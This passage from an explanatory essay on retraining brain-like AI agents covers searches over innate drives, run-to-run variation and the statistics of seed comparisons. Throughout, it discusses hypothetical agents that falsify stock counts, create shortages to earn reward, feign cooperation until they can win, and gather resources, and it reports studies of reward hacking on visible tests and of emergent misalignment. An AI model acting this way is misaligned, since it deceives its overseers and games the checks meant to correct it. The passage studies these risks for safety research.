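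The evidence on skill doesn't settle the choice. Old networks often learn new things less well than fresh ones, but the loss varies by task, and researchers are getting better at avoiding it. The case for a full restart depends more on what the old agent knows and wants, and there is hardly any direct evidence about that. New drives alone might be enough for a weak agent whose fault appears in everyday situations. For an agent that understands its own training, a full restart is the only one of the three options that doesn't require developers to find everything worth removing.

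### When a rerun comes too late

All three options assume that the developers still control the agent, and copying the agent weakens that control. If a thousand copies of the hospital agent are working in a thousand hospitals, the developers can still retrain from scratch, but they also have to recall every copy. Each copy has kept learning since it left, so the copies no longer have exactly the same values, and some may be more willing to return than others.

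A leak is worse, because anybody with the weights could start the hoarder again, even after the developers had trained a better agent. Byrnes expects that if anyone trains a brain-like AGI in a large data centre, its weights will eventually end up on the dark web. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could plausibly run such an agent, even if training it took far more hardware.

The agent might also gain resources of its own. Byrnes points out that Warren Buffett got his fortune and Joseph Stalin his power through their own initiative, without anyone deciding to give it to them. An agent with internet access could earn money, rent computers and run more copies of itself. If training its replacement took months, the agent could use that time to strengthen its position.

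Byrnes made these arguments in a reply to Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who co-founded Numenta and Vicarious and later joined DeepMind. George also expects general intelligence to come from brain-like algorithms, but he is much less worried because he thinks AI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems as they arise and adapt.

Early agents would presumably be bad at deception and unable to survive outside their developers' computers, so their faults would do limited harm. Those faults would also give developers practice in correcting drives. Retraining from scratch would be easiest at this stage, before anyone depended on the agent or had copied it widely.

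Byrnes doesn't dispute that development will be gradual, but he thinks the useful time to react may be short. Hardly anyone pays attention to a new kind of algorithm while it works badly. He thinks most of the research needed to make brain-like agents dangerous may already be finished by the time they impress people. That could leave a couple of years, or no time at all, before they become dangerous. He guesses the world would by then have enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-level agents.

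He also doubts that small problems would lead to the right corrections. People might conclude that AGI causes only small problems, and fix each one in a way that wouldn't work for larger ones. Minor failures also may not come before a serious one. People planning a military coup usually act loyal until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt, and a capable agent with unwanted values would have the same reason to cooperate until it expected to win.

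Whether George or Byrnes is right may depend on the fault. If a ward runs out of dressings, staff will complain within a day, while the agent is still easy to replace. George has this sort of problem in mind. But nobody will complain about a false stock count that nobody can check, and an agent that benefits from the error has good reason to keep it small. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to give brain-like agents good motivations before anyone finishes the learning algorithm, so that they don't have to discover the mistake from the first capable agent.

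## Finding corrected drives through repeated training runs

The developers of the hospital agent have decided to start again and need new drives. Drives B reward the agent for meeting requests, but it could earn that reward by causing shortages and then relieving them. The developers could add a drive to discourage this, raise a new agent, look at the result and adjust the drives again. Automating this procedure gives an outer-loop search, which Byrnes thinks programmers may well use to set the strengths of drives. Each training run is the inner loop, while the outer loop compares the adult agents that different drives produce and picks the next drives to try.

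### Scoring a whole lifetime

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes this kind of search. It distinguishes between the reward function r, which the agent learns from, and the fitness function F, which scores the agent's behavior over its whole life. In nature, F might count an animal's offspring. For the hospital agent, it might count the patients whose supplies arrived on time and subtract a large penalty for each falsified stock count.

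To test one reward function, the researchers pick an environment at random, put an untrained agent in it and let the agent learn from r for its whole life. They then calculate F. After doing this in many environments, they take the average. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions under consideration, h is the life history of an agent that learned from r, and E is the average over environments and chance events. "Argmax" means the r that makes this average largest.

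The search varies the drives and averages over upbringing and seed. It scores only what agents do, so two sets of drives could earn the same score but produce agents with different learned values. Developers also have to choose F, and any gap in it could favour agents that merely pass the test. A later section covers this danger.

### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Rewarding the agent for fitness itself, the obvious choice, can be a mistake. Singh and his co-authors showed why, using a simulated world of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another. They stay there for the agent's whole life of 75,000 steps, but may be in different corners for the next agent.

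Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agent therefore has to keep travelling between food and water.

The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst but ignored location, so every agent still had to learn where to go. The best one they found was:

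| Agent's state | Fitness gained per step | Best reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Thirst has no direct effect on fitness, but under the best reward function a hungry agent gets 0.04 less reward per step while it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalised thirst. An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that a drink in one corner made a later meal in another possible. With a penalty for thirst, drinking immediately increases its reward. The penalty has to be the right size, though. Fitness peaked sharply at 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

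A second experiment gave agents something like a childhood. Food was available only from boxes, and an agent had to eat it right after opening one. For the first half of a 20,000-step life, all the boxes were empty, so no agent could gain fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open, so the agents spent their childhood opening boxes and were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

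*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a third experiment in which the difference was much larger. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the bird couldn't see it from a distance. The bird planned with a learned world-model that couldn't represent this rule, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

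Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms. Birds that moved at random caught 60.5, and birds with the best reward function caught 408.7. That function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird hadn't taken recently, which made the bird search all the corridors in turn.

Singh and his co-authors conclude that a major function of such drives is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor world-model. An agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a sufficiently good learning algorithm could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. The optimal reward function therefore depends on the agent, so if the developers improve the learning algorithm, they may also need different drives.

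### Experiments with cooperative drives

Scoring whether an agent considers other people's interests is harder than counting worms. The closest experiments are games in which selfish agents end up worse off as a group.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two such games, each with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. Ordinary learning agents failed to cooperate in either game.

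The researchers added two drives from behavioural economics. One penalises an agent for earning less than others, as a simple model of envy, and the other penalises it for earning more, as a simple model of guilt. In the original economic model, agent i receives

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own payoff, N is the number of players, α is the strength of envy, β is the strength of guilt, and each sum runs over the other players j. Hughes and his co-authors tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

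Suppose one player has ten apples and the other four have four each. Guilt subtracts 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 from the first player's payoff, leaving 9.7. Envy subtracts 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 from each of the other players' payoffs, leaving −3.5. Players in the games eat their apples at different times, so the researchers compared smoothed totals of recent rewards instead of rewards at a single moment.

The better drive depended on the game. In Cleanup, guilt increased cooperation if enough players had it, while envy did not. In Harvest, guilt helped slightly and envy helped much more, even when only one player in five was envious. Players could fine each other, and envious players fined the greedy ones.

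Hughes and colleagues argue that both drives help by making consequences arrive sooner. An agent is slow to learn that stripping an orchard will leave it hungry much later, but guilt or a fine follows almost at once. The thirst penalty worked in a similar way.

Developers might be uneasy about using this result. Envy scored well in Harvest because the envious players could punish greedy ones and no player was much more powerful than the rest. The experiment is no evidence that strong envy would be safe in an agent far more capable than the people around it, but a search that scored only the harvest would still select it.

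Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used the same two games but found the drives by evolutionary search. A small neural network with 14 adjustable numbers converted the reward each player had recently received, or expected to receive, into an extra reward for the agent. The researchers trained a population of 50 agents, drawing groups of five to play in 500 copies of a game at once.

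In one version, Wang and her co-authors gave every agent its own reward network and judged the network by that agent's score. Evolutionary theory predicts that this won't produce altruism if agents meet at random, because selfish agents can exploit generous ones. The researchers therefore also tried either grouping cooperative agents together or giving all five players the same reward network and judging it by the group's total score. They report that the shared network resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed drive.

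The developers of the hospital agent would face the same choice about what to score. If F measured only how well the agent's own store performed, the search might favour drives that led the agent to take stock from the store next door. Scoring the whole hospital would remove the advantage of doing so.

In the experiment, however, agents inherited the learned weights of successful predecessors while their drives continued to change, so it was not a series of reruns. Inheriting weights saves agents from relearning basic skills, but their final behavior may partly reflect drives they no longer have, as the earlier evidence on changing goals suggests. To check the result, developers would have to train new agents from scratch with the final drives.

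Researchers can also test a drive they designed themselves. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) describes a helper agent that tries to maximise another agent's choices without knowing what that agent wants. In three environments, the helper matched, and sometimes outperformed, helpers trained with direct supervision. Cannell similarly suggests building agents that seek the empowerment of others.

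A drive to give people more choices wouldn't require the hospital's developers to list everything a nurse might want. But having more choices doesn't always help. A nurse treating a bleeding patient needs one suitable dressing quickly, and an agent rewarded for offering forty kinds might waste her time.

### How many combinations there are

Suppose the developers have written ten drives and want to try each at half strength, normal strength and double strength. There are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. To allow for chance, they might raise five agents with each combination, which would take 295,245 training runs. Even with only one agent per combination, the search would take about five years if each run lasted a month and a thousand ran at once.

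In the worm experiment, doubling all the rewards did not change behaviour, so only their proportions mattered. If that were also true of the new agent, the developers could skip 1,024 of the 59,049 combinations, because each of those has the same proportions as another on the list.

Changing one drive at a time requires far fewer training runs. The developers would need to test only 21 combinations: the normal settings, plus two changes to each of the ten drives. They could also test every pair of changes to different drives, bringing the total to 201. But they would miss any good combination that required changes to three or more drives.

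Developers could instead choose combinations at random. If 1% of all combinations were acceptable, 299 random choices would have a 95% chance of including at least one. That number is manageable, but developers would have to be able to recognise an acceptable agent, and fewer than 1% of combinations may be acceptable.

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to try next. Singh and colleagues used one in the worm experiment, testing more reward settings where finer detail was needed. This saves many runs if similar drives produce similar conduct, but it could miss a good setting. In the thirst experiment, someone who tried penalties of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would probably have concluded that the drive was useless and never tried 0.04.

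Developers could also save training time by stopping agents that start badly, but this could discard some of the best drives. Cannell expects an agent's alignment, meaning how far it acts as others would want it to, to fluctuate as it grows up. He points out that even the most altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. Developers might therefore have to let every agent reach adulthood, which would remove much of the saving.

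### Small agents first

The largest saving would probably come from trying most combinations on small agents and training full-sized agents with only the most promising ones. Developers of the largest language models already do something like this. As Byrnes notes, their training runs are too expensive for an ordinary search over settings such as the learning rate, so they extrapolate from much smaller models.

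Drives may not carry over so well. One reason follows from the work of Singh and his co-authors. If drives compensate for an agent's weaknesses, the best drives for a weak agent may not suit a strong one. A powerful urge to repeat neglected actions made the bird a better hunter because its world-model was poor. In an agent with a better model, the same urge might just waste time.

Small agents may also be unable to do what developers worry about most. In Byrnes's example, a drive to increase a company's bank balance would look good in every test on agents too weak to borrow money or hack into a bank. Testing more small agents wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developers would need to repeat the comparison with increasingly capable agents and check whether the ranking of the drives changed. If it changed at every size, they would have little reason to trust the last ranking when they built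 a larger agent.

The social setting can also alter the result. In Harvest, one envious player could improve the behaviour of four others because they all played by the same rules. An agent that people couldn't fine, or even keep up with, would learn under different conditions. Small experiments are better at ruling drives out than at confirming them. A drive that makes weak agents hoard or lie has already failed, although a more capable agent might avoid the fault.

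### Whether any combination would be safe

A search can only choose among the options people give it. Byrnes makes this point with the Evolved Transformer, a neural-network design that So and colleagues found by automated search in 2019. They described their search space as large, but Byrnes calculates that the search supplied only 385 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 385 yes-or-no questions. Human programmers supplied the rest, including code that contains far more information.

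Picking one of 59,049 combinations supplies less than 16 bits of information. That may be enough to balance ten drives correctly, but it won't add an eleventh. Byrnes was arguing against the idea that an evolution-like search would design a whole AGI, but his argument also implies a limit on what a search could contribute to retraining. If the original drives were bad because the developers had left out something essential, changing the strengths of those drives wouldn't supply it.

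His more serious objection is that every combination in the search might produce a callous agent that tries to kill people. He thinks this could very easily happen. The falsified stock counts are a small example, since no change in the strength of the penalty would stop them. If all ten drives had flaws of this kind, there might be no safe mixture of them.

The formula for r* picks the highest score in R, however low that score is. If 59,048 combinations produced agents that killed their developers and one produced an agent that only imprisoned them, that last combination would count as optimal. Developers would need to set a minimum standard in advance and be willing to reject every agent if none met it.

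A complete failure would also be hard to interpret. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says it would be good to find out if no reward function would make a powerful agent care about people's welfare. But a failed search would show only that the developers hadn't found a suitable drive among those they tried, and a drive that nobody had thought of might still work.

The developers could widen the search by letting it construct new drives, as Wang and her co-authors did, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Three values for each of the 14 numbers in their reward network, which could respond only to the players' rewards, would give 4,782,969 combinations. A much freer search might find something new, but it could also produce drives that the developers couldn't understand. Byrnes considers careful design of the steering subsystem one of the most powerful ways to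 control an agent's motivations, and a freer search would give up part of that control.

### The case for trying anyway

Cannell is much more hopeful about finding good designs through testing. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he notes that engineers test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, where failures are cheaper and safer. He also argues that AI researchers have made progress on vision, speech and games by trying competing designs on shared tests and gradually making the tests harder. He proposes testing designs for altruism in the same way, starting with small societies of simulated agents and working up to agents of human ability.

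Panels of people would watch the agents in situations where their choices affected others, and score their conduct. Narrower AI systems could then learn to predict these scores, so that the developers could judge many more agents. The agents wouldn't know about the scores or learn from them directly, but the scores would still shape later generations because the developers would use them to decide which designs to keep.

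Cannell thinks that the central difficulty is balancing an agent's selfish drives, which help it become capable, against its altruistic ones as it develops. Repeated training runs suit this problem because, if both kinds of drive are present and some mixture of them works, developers could find it without fully understanding why it works. They couldn't fix a missing drive this way, but the failures could give them new ideas about what to add.

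The disagreement therefore depends largely on what is in the search space. Cannell believes that AGI will resemble the brain closely enough for developers to improve on its existing mechanisms for empathy, altruism and love. Byrnes also wants to start from human social instincts, but he is far less sure that developers can reach a usable version. Engineers refining a car start with one that drives, but nobody has even a small brain-like agent with dependable human kindness, so finding the first successful design may be much harder than improving it.

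### Which human drives to include

Byrnes's current thinking, which he set out in 2026, is to begin with two social drives. Approval Reward is the drive that led the girl in the workshop towards good joinery. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure rewarding and their suffering unpleasant.

He thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. A powerful agent that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In people, he argues, Approval Reward counteracts this by encouraging pride and respect for social norms and for what others want. But it can also lead to status-seeking. An agent might lie to win approval or, if it were powerful enough, brainwash people into admiring it.

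An outer-loop search could adjust the balance between the two drives. Byrnes imagines a debate between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. The optimist argues that extremely strong sympathy would produce the pleasure-maximising agent and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overwhelming everything else. The pessimist accepts this only tentatively and points out that nobody knows where the range is.

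The optimist's argument may not hold. Strengthening an agent's sympathy might take it straight from flattering people to drugging them, with no safe range in between. The right setting might also shift as the agent became more capable. Repeated training runs could help show whether a particular agent has either problem, provided that tests revealed its dangerous plans.

Byrnes would try to leave out the drives behind spite. In his model, the same innate circuits make a friend's suffering unpleasant and an enemy's suffering enjoyable, so programmers could make the agent treat everyone as a friend. But he warns that removing a major human emotion might make the agent less able to feel what a spiteful person feels. He suggests that such an emotion might have to remain at a very low strength, or be present only temporarily during training. Either option would add another setting to the search.

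The agent also needs a way to tell which things deserve sympathy. If it is too selective, it may be indifferent to some people. If it isn't selective enough, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes suggests using trained detectors for human faces and speech, which developers could test separately before training a whole agent.

Another candidate is a drive to dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. Byrnes thinks this could combine with Approval Reward to produce pride in being honest and clear, and he believes something similar happened to him. An agent with this temperament might tell its developers unwelcome truths. The drive is part of his favourite plan, though he says he expects the plan to fail and favours it only because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

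He also warns against copying human drives exactly. They have so far operated in human bodies and cultures and at human speed, so the same drives might have different effects in an AGI.

Human personalities could still provide some evidence before anyone pays for a search. Byrnes suspects that personalities differ partly because the same innate drives are stronger in some people than in others, and he plans to compare this idea with the large body of research on personality. If he is right, billions of people have already lived with many different strengths of sympathy and the desire for approval. Nobody controlled their upbringings, and none of them had the power of an advanced AGI, but how they turned out might help developers decide which of the 59,049 combinations to try first.

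## How much artificial agents differ from one run to the next

A search for better drives ranks them by how the resulting agents behave. But two agents with the same drives and the same starting environment can still turn out differently, and if they differ a lot, the ranking will mostly reflect luck. Nobody can measure this variation in brain-like agents yet. Researchers have measured it many times in present-day systems, but nearly always as a difference in skill, and they have far less evidence about differences in what agents want.

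### Where the differences come from

Two untrained agents behave slightly differently because their starting weights are random, and each then explores partly at random. Many algorithms also store past events and relearn them in randomly chosen batches, which changes the order of experience. If several agents train together, each is part of the others' environment, so chance events in one agent's training affect the rest. Hardware timing also matters because a graphics processor adds many numbers at once and rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

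*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment that separated several of these sources. When the researchers controlled all of them, every run was identical. Hardware timing alone made runs differ, though by less than exploration or starting weights did. The differences grew during training, probably because each small change led to others.

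Reusing a seed is not enough to repeat an agent's childhood unless the hardware is also deterministic. It also doesn't hold luck constant when the drives change. An agent with drives B might make a different choice from an agent with drives A on the first morning, and from then on the same random numbers would apply to different situations. Developers comparing two sets of drives therefore need many seeds for each.

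### How an early accident grows

An agent's choices determine much of what it experiences next, whereas an image classifier is trained on the same photographs whatever it answers. A small accident can therefore affect everything the agent experiences afterwards.

Suppose the hospital agent can find out what a ward needs by walking there, which gets a useful answer 80% of the time, or by phoning, which gets one 60% of the time. A useful answer earns a reward of 1 and a useless one earns 0. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each method and updates the estimate by a tenth of the error each time, as in the earlier learning rule. It tries each method once, then always uses the one with the higher estimate.

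If the first walk fails and the first call succeeds, the estimates are 0 for walking and 0.1 for telephoning. Later failures will lower the estimate for telephoning but never bring it down to 0, so the agent will never walk to a ward again. This happens to 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of agents, which settle on the worse method because of two events on their first day.

A real agent would keep exploring and might eventually discover that walking works better. By then it could have spent months dealing only with the senior nurses who answer the telephone, and have learned to please them. An agent that walked would have met the porters and cleaners too. Both agents could earn plenty of reward under drives B, so further training might never make their values converge again.

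Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared how much performance varies between runs in image classification and in reinforcement learning. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the range of possible scores. For their image classifiers, the gap was at most 5%. For reinforcement learning, they ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. One of these algorithms, PPO, had an average gap of about 29% on the 21 tasks they used to compare algorithms. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of its runs failed.

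An average score can hide how much agents differ between runs. Most of the score distributions were not bell-shaped, and some had two peaks, one for agents that had learned the task and another for agents that hadn't. In those cases, the average doesn't describe any of the agents. If a set of drives produced either kind agents or callous ones, with few in between, it would be just as misleading to report that the agents were fairly kind on average.

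TD-MPC, which plans with a learned world-model, varied the least of the algorithms, with an average gap of about 12%. This is mildly encouraging, since Byrnes thinks the brain also uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning. But low variation doesn't imply good performance, and on 17 of 48 tasks even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below a fifth of the maximum.

### Why a few runs can mislead

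In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed as if the groups had used different algorithms (p = 0.0016 on a standard statistical test).

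Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of these splits are bound to look unusual. Developers who raised five agents with each of two sets of drives would see only one split, and couldn't tell whether it was an unusual one. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

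Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. Most earlier results on this set of games came from three or five runs, but measuring an algorithm's median score reliably took 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs in each group, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of 20%. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results was probably better.

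"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. It is steadier than the median and needs fewer runs. That makes sense for comparing skill, but it would be a poor way to judge drives, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the agents, which would include the ones developers most need to know about.

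### Agents that match in training and differ elsewhere

All these experiments measured scores, and agents can vary in skill without varying in values, or the reverse. Reward pushes agents toward similar skills, since an agent that earns little reward keeps getting signals to change. But training can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward, as in goal misgeneralisation, so equally skilled agents could have quite different values.

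Such hidden differences can be large in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the kind used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

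The researchers then tested the 100 models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence contains the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, although the models would have looked interchangeable on a test that resembled their training. Some had evidently come to rely much more than others on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one.

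D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, because the training task leaves the choice between equally good solutions to chance. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9% and varied between classifiers with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Similar differences appeared in larger classifiers that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of images. Ten models for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera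 that was not used in their training.

A hospital agent would face many such changes after release. If the developers tested agents only in situations like the ones they were raised in, they could get the same good result from every seed and still not know what the next agent would do in an epidemic.

### What little evidence there is on values

Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closest to running the same experiment for goals, using maze agents whose skill and preference they measured separately. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96. With plain black backgrounds, agents all trained to reach a yellow line split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred red also lost some skill, so even in this experiment the two kinds of variation were not completely separate.

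Li (2024), in *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, built small networks on principles from animal brains, without giving them an explicit reward function. When the networks had a choice of tasks, they formed preferences that depended on their starting state and on random noise. Li could bias these preferences by changing the network's architecture or learning rate. These results suggest that developers might be able to make a good outcome more likely but not guarantee it.

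More recent experiments concern misbehaviour in language models. *hacktrace* (2026) reports on models learning to write computer programs, some of which learned to pass the tests they could see while failing the full set. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The researchers trained ten seeds with a setting called λ at 0 and ten with it at 10:

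| End state | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |
| Collapsed (passed no tests) | 2 | 1 |

Setting λ to 10 seems to have helped, but all three outcomes occurred in both groups. If λ had no effect, a difference in hacking as large as seven versus two would occur in about 7% of experiments like this one. The difference in honest models is better evidence, since one that large would occur in about 2%. Developers who trained only seeds 5 and 7 with λ at 10 would have got two models that hacked, and might have abandoned a useful change.

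Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it express harmful aims on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied this effect in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by training 12 open-source models with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one.

The timing of misalignment also varied. The researchers saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that showed no significant misalignment. For one large model, this came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, out of about 40 steps. Developers who had learned from the first run that step 20 was safe would have inspected the second run too late. A brain-like agent might similarly reach a dangerous stage earlier in one childhood than in another.

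Other results suggest that the seed matters less. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds to train language models on material that favoured one political party to varying degrees. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method, so models trained on the same mixture mostly ended up with similar leanings. The training material in that experiment expressed the preference directly, whereas a brain-like agent would have to form its values from drives that may not refer to them at all.

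Some traits may also vary less between runs than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of a model that learned to reason in Greek. All three always reasoned in Greek, at similar length, but the share of questions they never answered in the requested form was 10%, 41% and 3%. Developers might find, for example, that every agent trained with certain drives is curious, but that its honesty depends on the random seed.

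Larger systems may differ less between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first converged in their next-word predictions, then diverged sharply, and later slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and small ones never reconverged. If values behaved the same way, chance differences between young agents might fade as they developed. That would fit Byrnes's suggestion that an agent's eventual values depend mainly on its drives and the world. But these language models were trained on the same text and didn't choose it, whereas an agent could keep avoiding experiences that might change its values.

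Nobody seems to have raised a large number of agents with the same drives in a rich world and compared what they wanted as adults. The next section covers a different kind of evidence, from twins and cloned animals.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the developers raise n agents with new drives and none of them turns out badly. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of this result is

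p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, but it overestimates the bound when n is small, so the table gives exact values.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rates up to this remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Drives that fail almost half the time could still produce five good agents in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, about the rate at which the strangest maze agents appeared, the developers would need about 1,500 runs without a failure.

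Comparing two sets of drives takes more runs than many people would expect. Suppose the old drives produce a bad agent 20% of the time and the new ones 5% of the time. A power analysis, the method that *How Many Random Seeds?* applies to reinforcement learning, gives the number of runs needed to detect the difference. With the usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is

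n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and m is their average. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.05, n is about 75 runs for each set of drives, or 150 in total. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% would take about 435 runs for each set.

With only five runs of each, the old drives would look no worse than the new ones 42% of the time, even though they fail four times as often. Small samples are enough when the effect is very large, like the hoarding in the invented crossed experiment. Drives that make an occasional disaster rare would be much harder to identify, and developers would need this kind of improvement most late in their search.

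The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If agents grow up in groups of five, one bully could make the other four turn out badly. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of agents by 1 + (g − 1)c, where g is the size of the group and c is the correlation between the outcomes of its members. With g = 5 and c = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 75 agents provide only as much information as 25 raised separately. If 1,000 agents grow up together in one simulated village, the effective number of runs could be closer to one than to 1,000.

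### Whether one good adult is enough

Developers can copy a trained agent, so they don't need innate drives that produce a good adult in every run. If one run in twenty produces a good adult, 59 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The developers can then delete the other agents and deploy a thousand copies of the good one.

On this view, variation is helpful because it gives developers a wide range of agents to choose from. If every run with the same drives produced the same bad agent, repeating the training would be useless, as with the stock counts that all 20 agents falsified.

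Anyone who raises many agents to get a good one still has to recognise it as an adult. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are good, and a test passes every good agent and one in ten of the bad ones. The test passes 50 good agents and 95 bad ones, so an agent that passes has only a 34% chance of being good. Raising more agents doesn't improve these odds, because it adds good and bad agents in the same proportion. A second test that passed every good agent and one in ten of the remaining bad ones would raise the figure to 84%. To do that, it would have to catch faults that the first test missed. A later section examines whether any test of conduct could be good enough.

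Choosing the agent with the best score may not help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The 15% of smaller models that scored highest on one set of questions did only 0.09% better than average on a second set, so their high scores had been almost entirely luck. Among the larger models, more of the differences in score carried over to new questions.

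A high score can even be a sign of cheating. In *hacktrace*, the two models with the highest scores on the visible tests at λ = 10 were the two hackers, so anyone who chose the best performer to copy would have copied a model that cheated.

An adult agent with good values also has to keep them. Evidence from current models is somewhat encouraging. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that copies of one model still refused very similar sets of harmful requests after separate rounds of safety training (a correlation of 0.984), while models from separate initial runs were less alike (0.811). But those copies were trained further on the same material in a different order, whereas a thousand copies of a brain-like agent working in a thousand hospitals would keep learning from different experiences. If each independently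 had a 0.1% chance per year of developing dangerous values, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within the first year.

Copying also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 5% of the adults that pass every test have a hidden fault. If the developers raise a thousand agents separately and release those that pass, about one in twenty of those released will have the fault, and the agents around it might expose it. If they instead copy a single adult that passed, there is a 5% chance that every copy will have the fault at the start; otherwise none will.

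If one training run produces a good adult agent, the next may not. Developers may have to start another run when they improve the learning algorithm or need an agent for different work. If the innate drives they chose produce a good adult in only one run out of twenty, the new agent will probably be bad, however well copies of the old one have behaved.

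## What twins and cloned animals show about repeating an upbringing

Identical twins and cloned animals are the closest natural equivalent to retraining an agent with unchanged drives. They have the same genes as their twin or fellow clones, and therefore almost the same innate drives, but each individual has its own childhood. The developers of the hospital agent would do something similar if they kept drives B and changed only the random seed.

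The match is imperfect because genes set the learning machinery as well as the drives. In the formula V = f(drives, upbringing, seed), identical twins share both the drives and f, while fraternal twins differ somewhat in both. A difference between the two kinds of twin could therefore come from a stronger sympathy drive or from faster learning. Upbringings also vary less than developers might like, since even twins raised in different families usually share a country, a language and a decade.

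| Case | Drives | Learning machinery | Upbringing |
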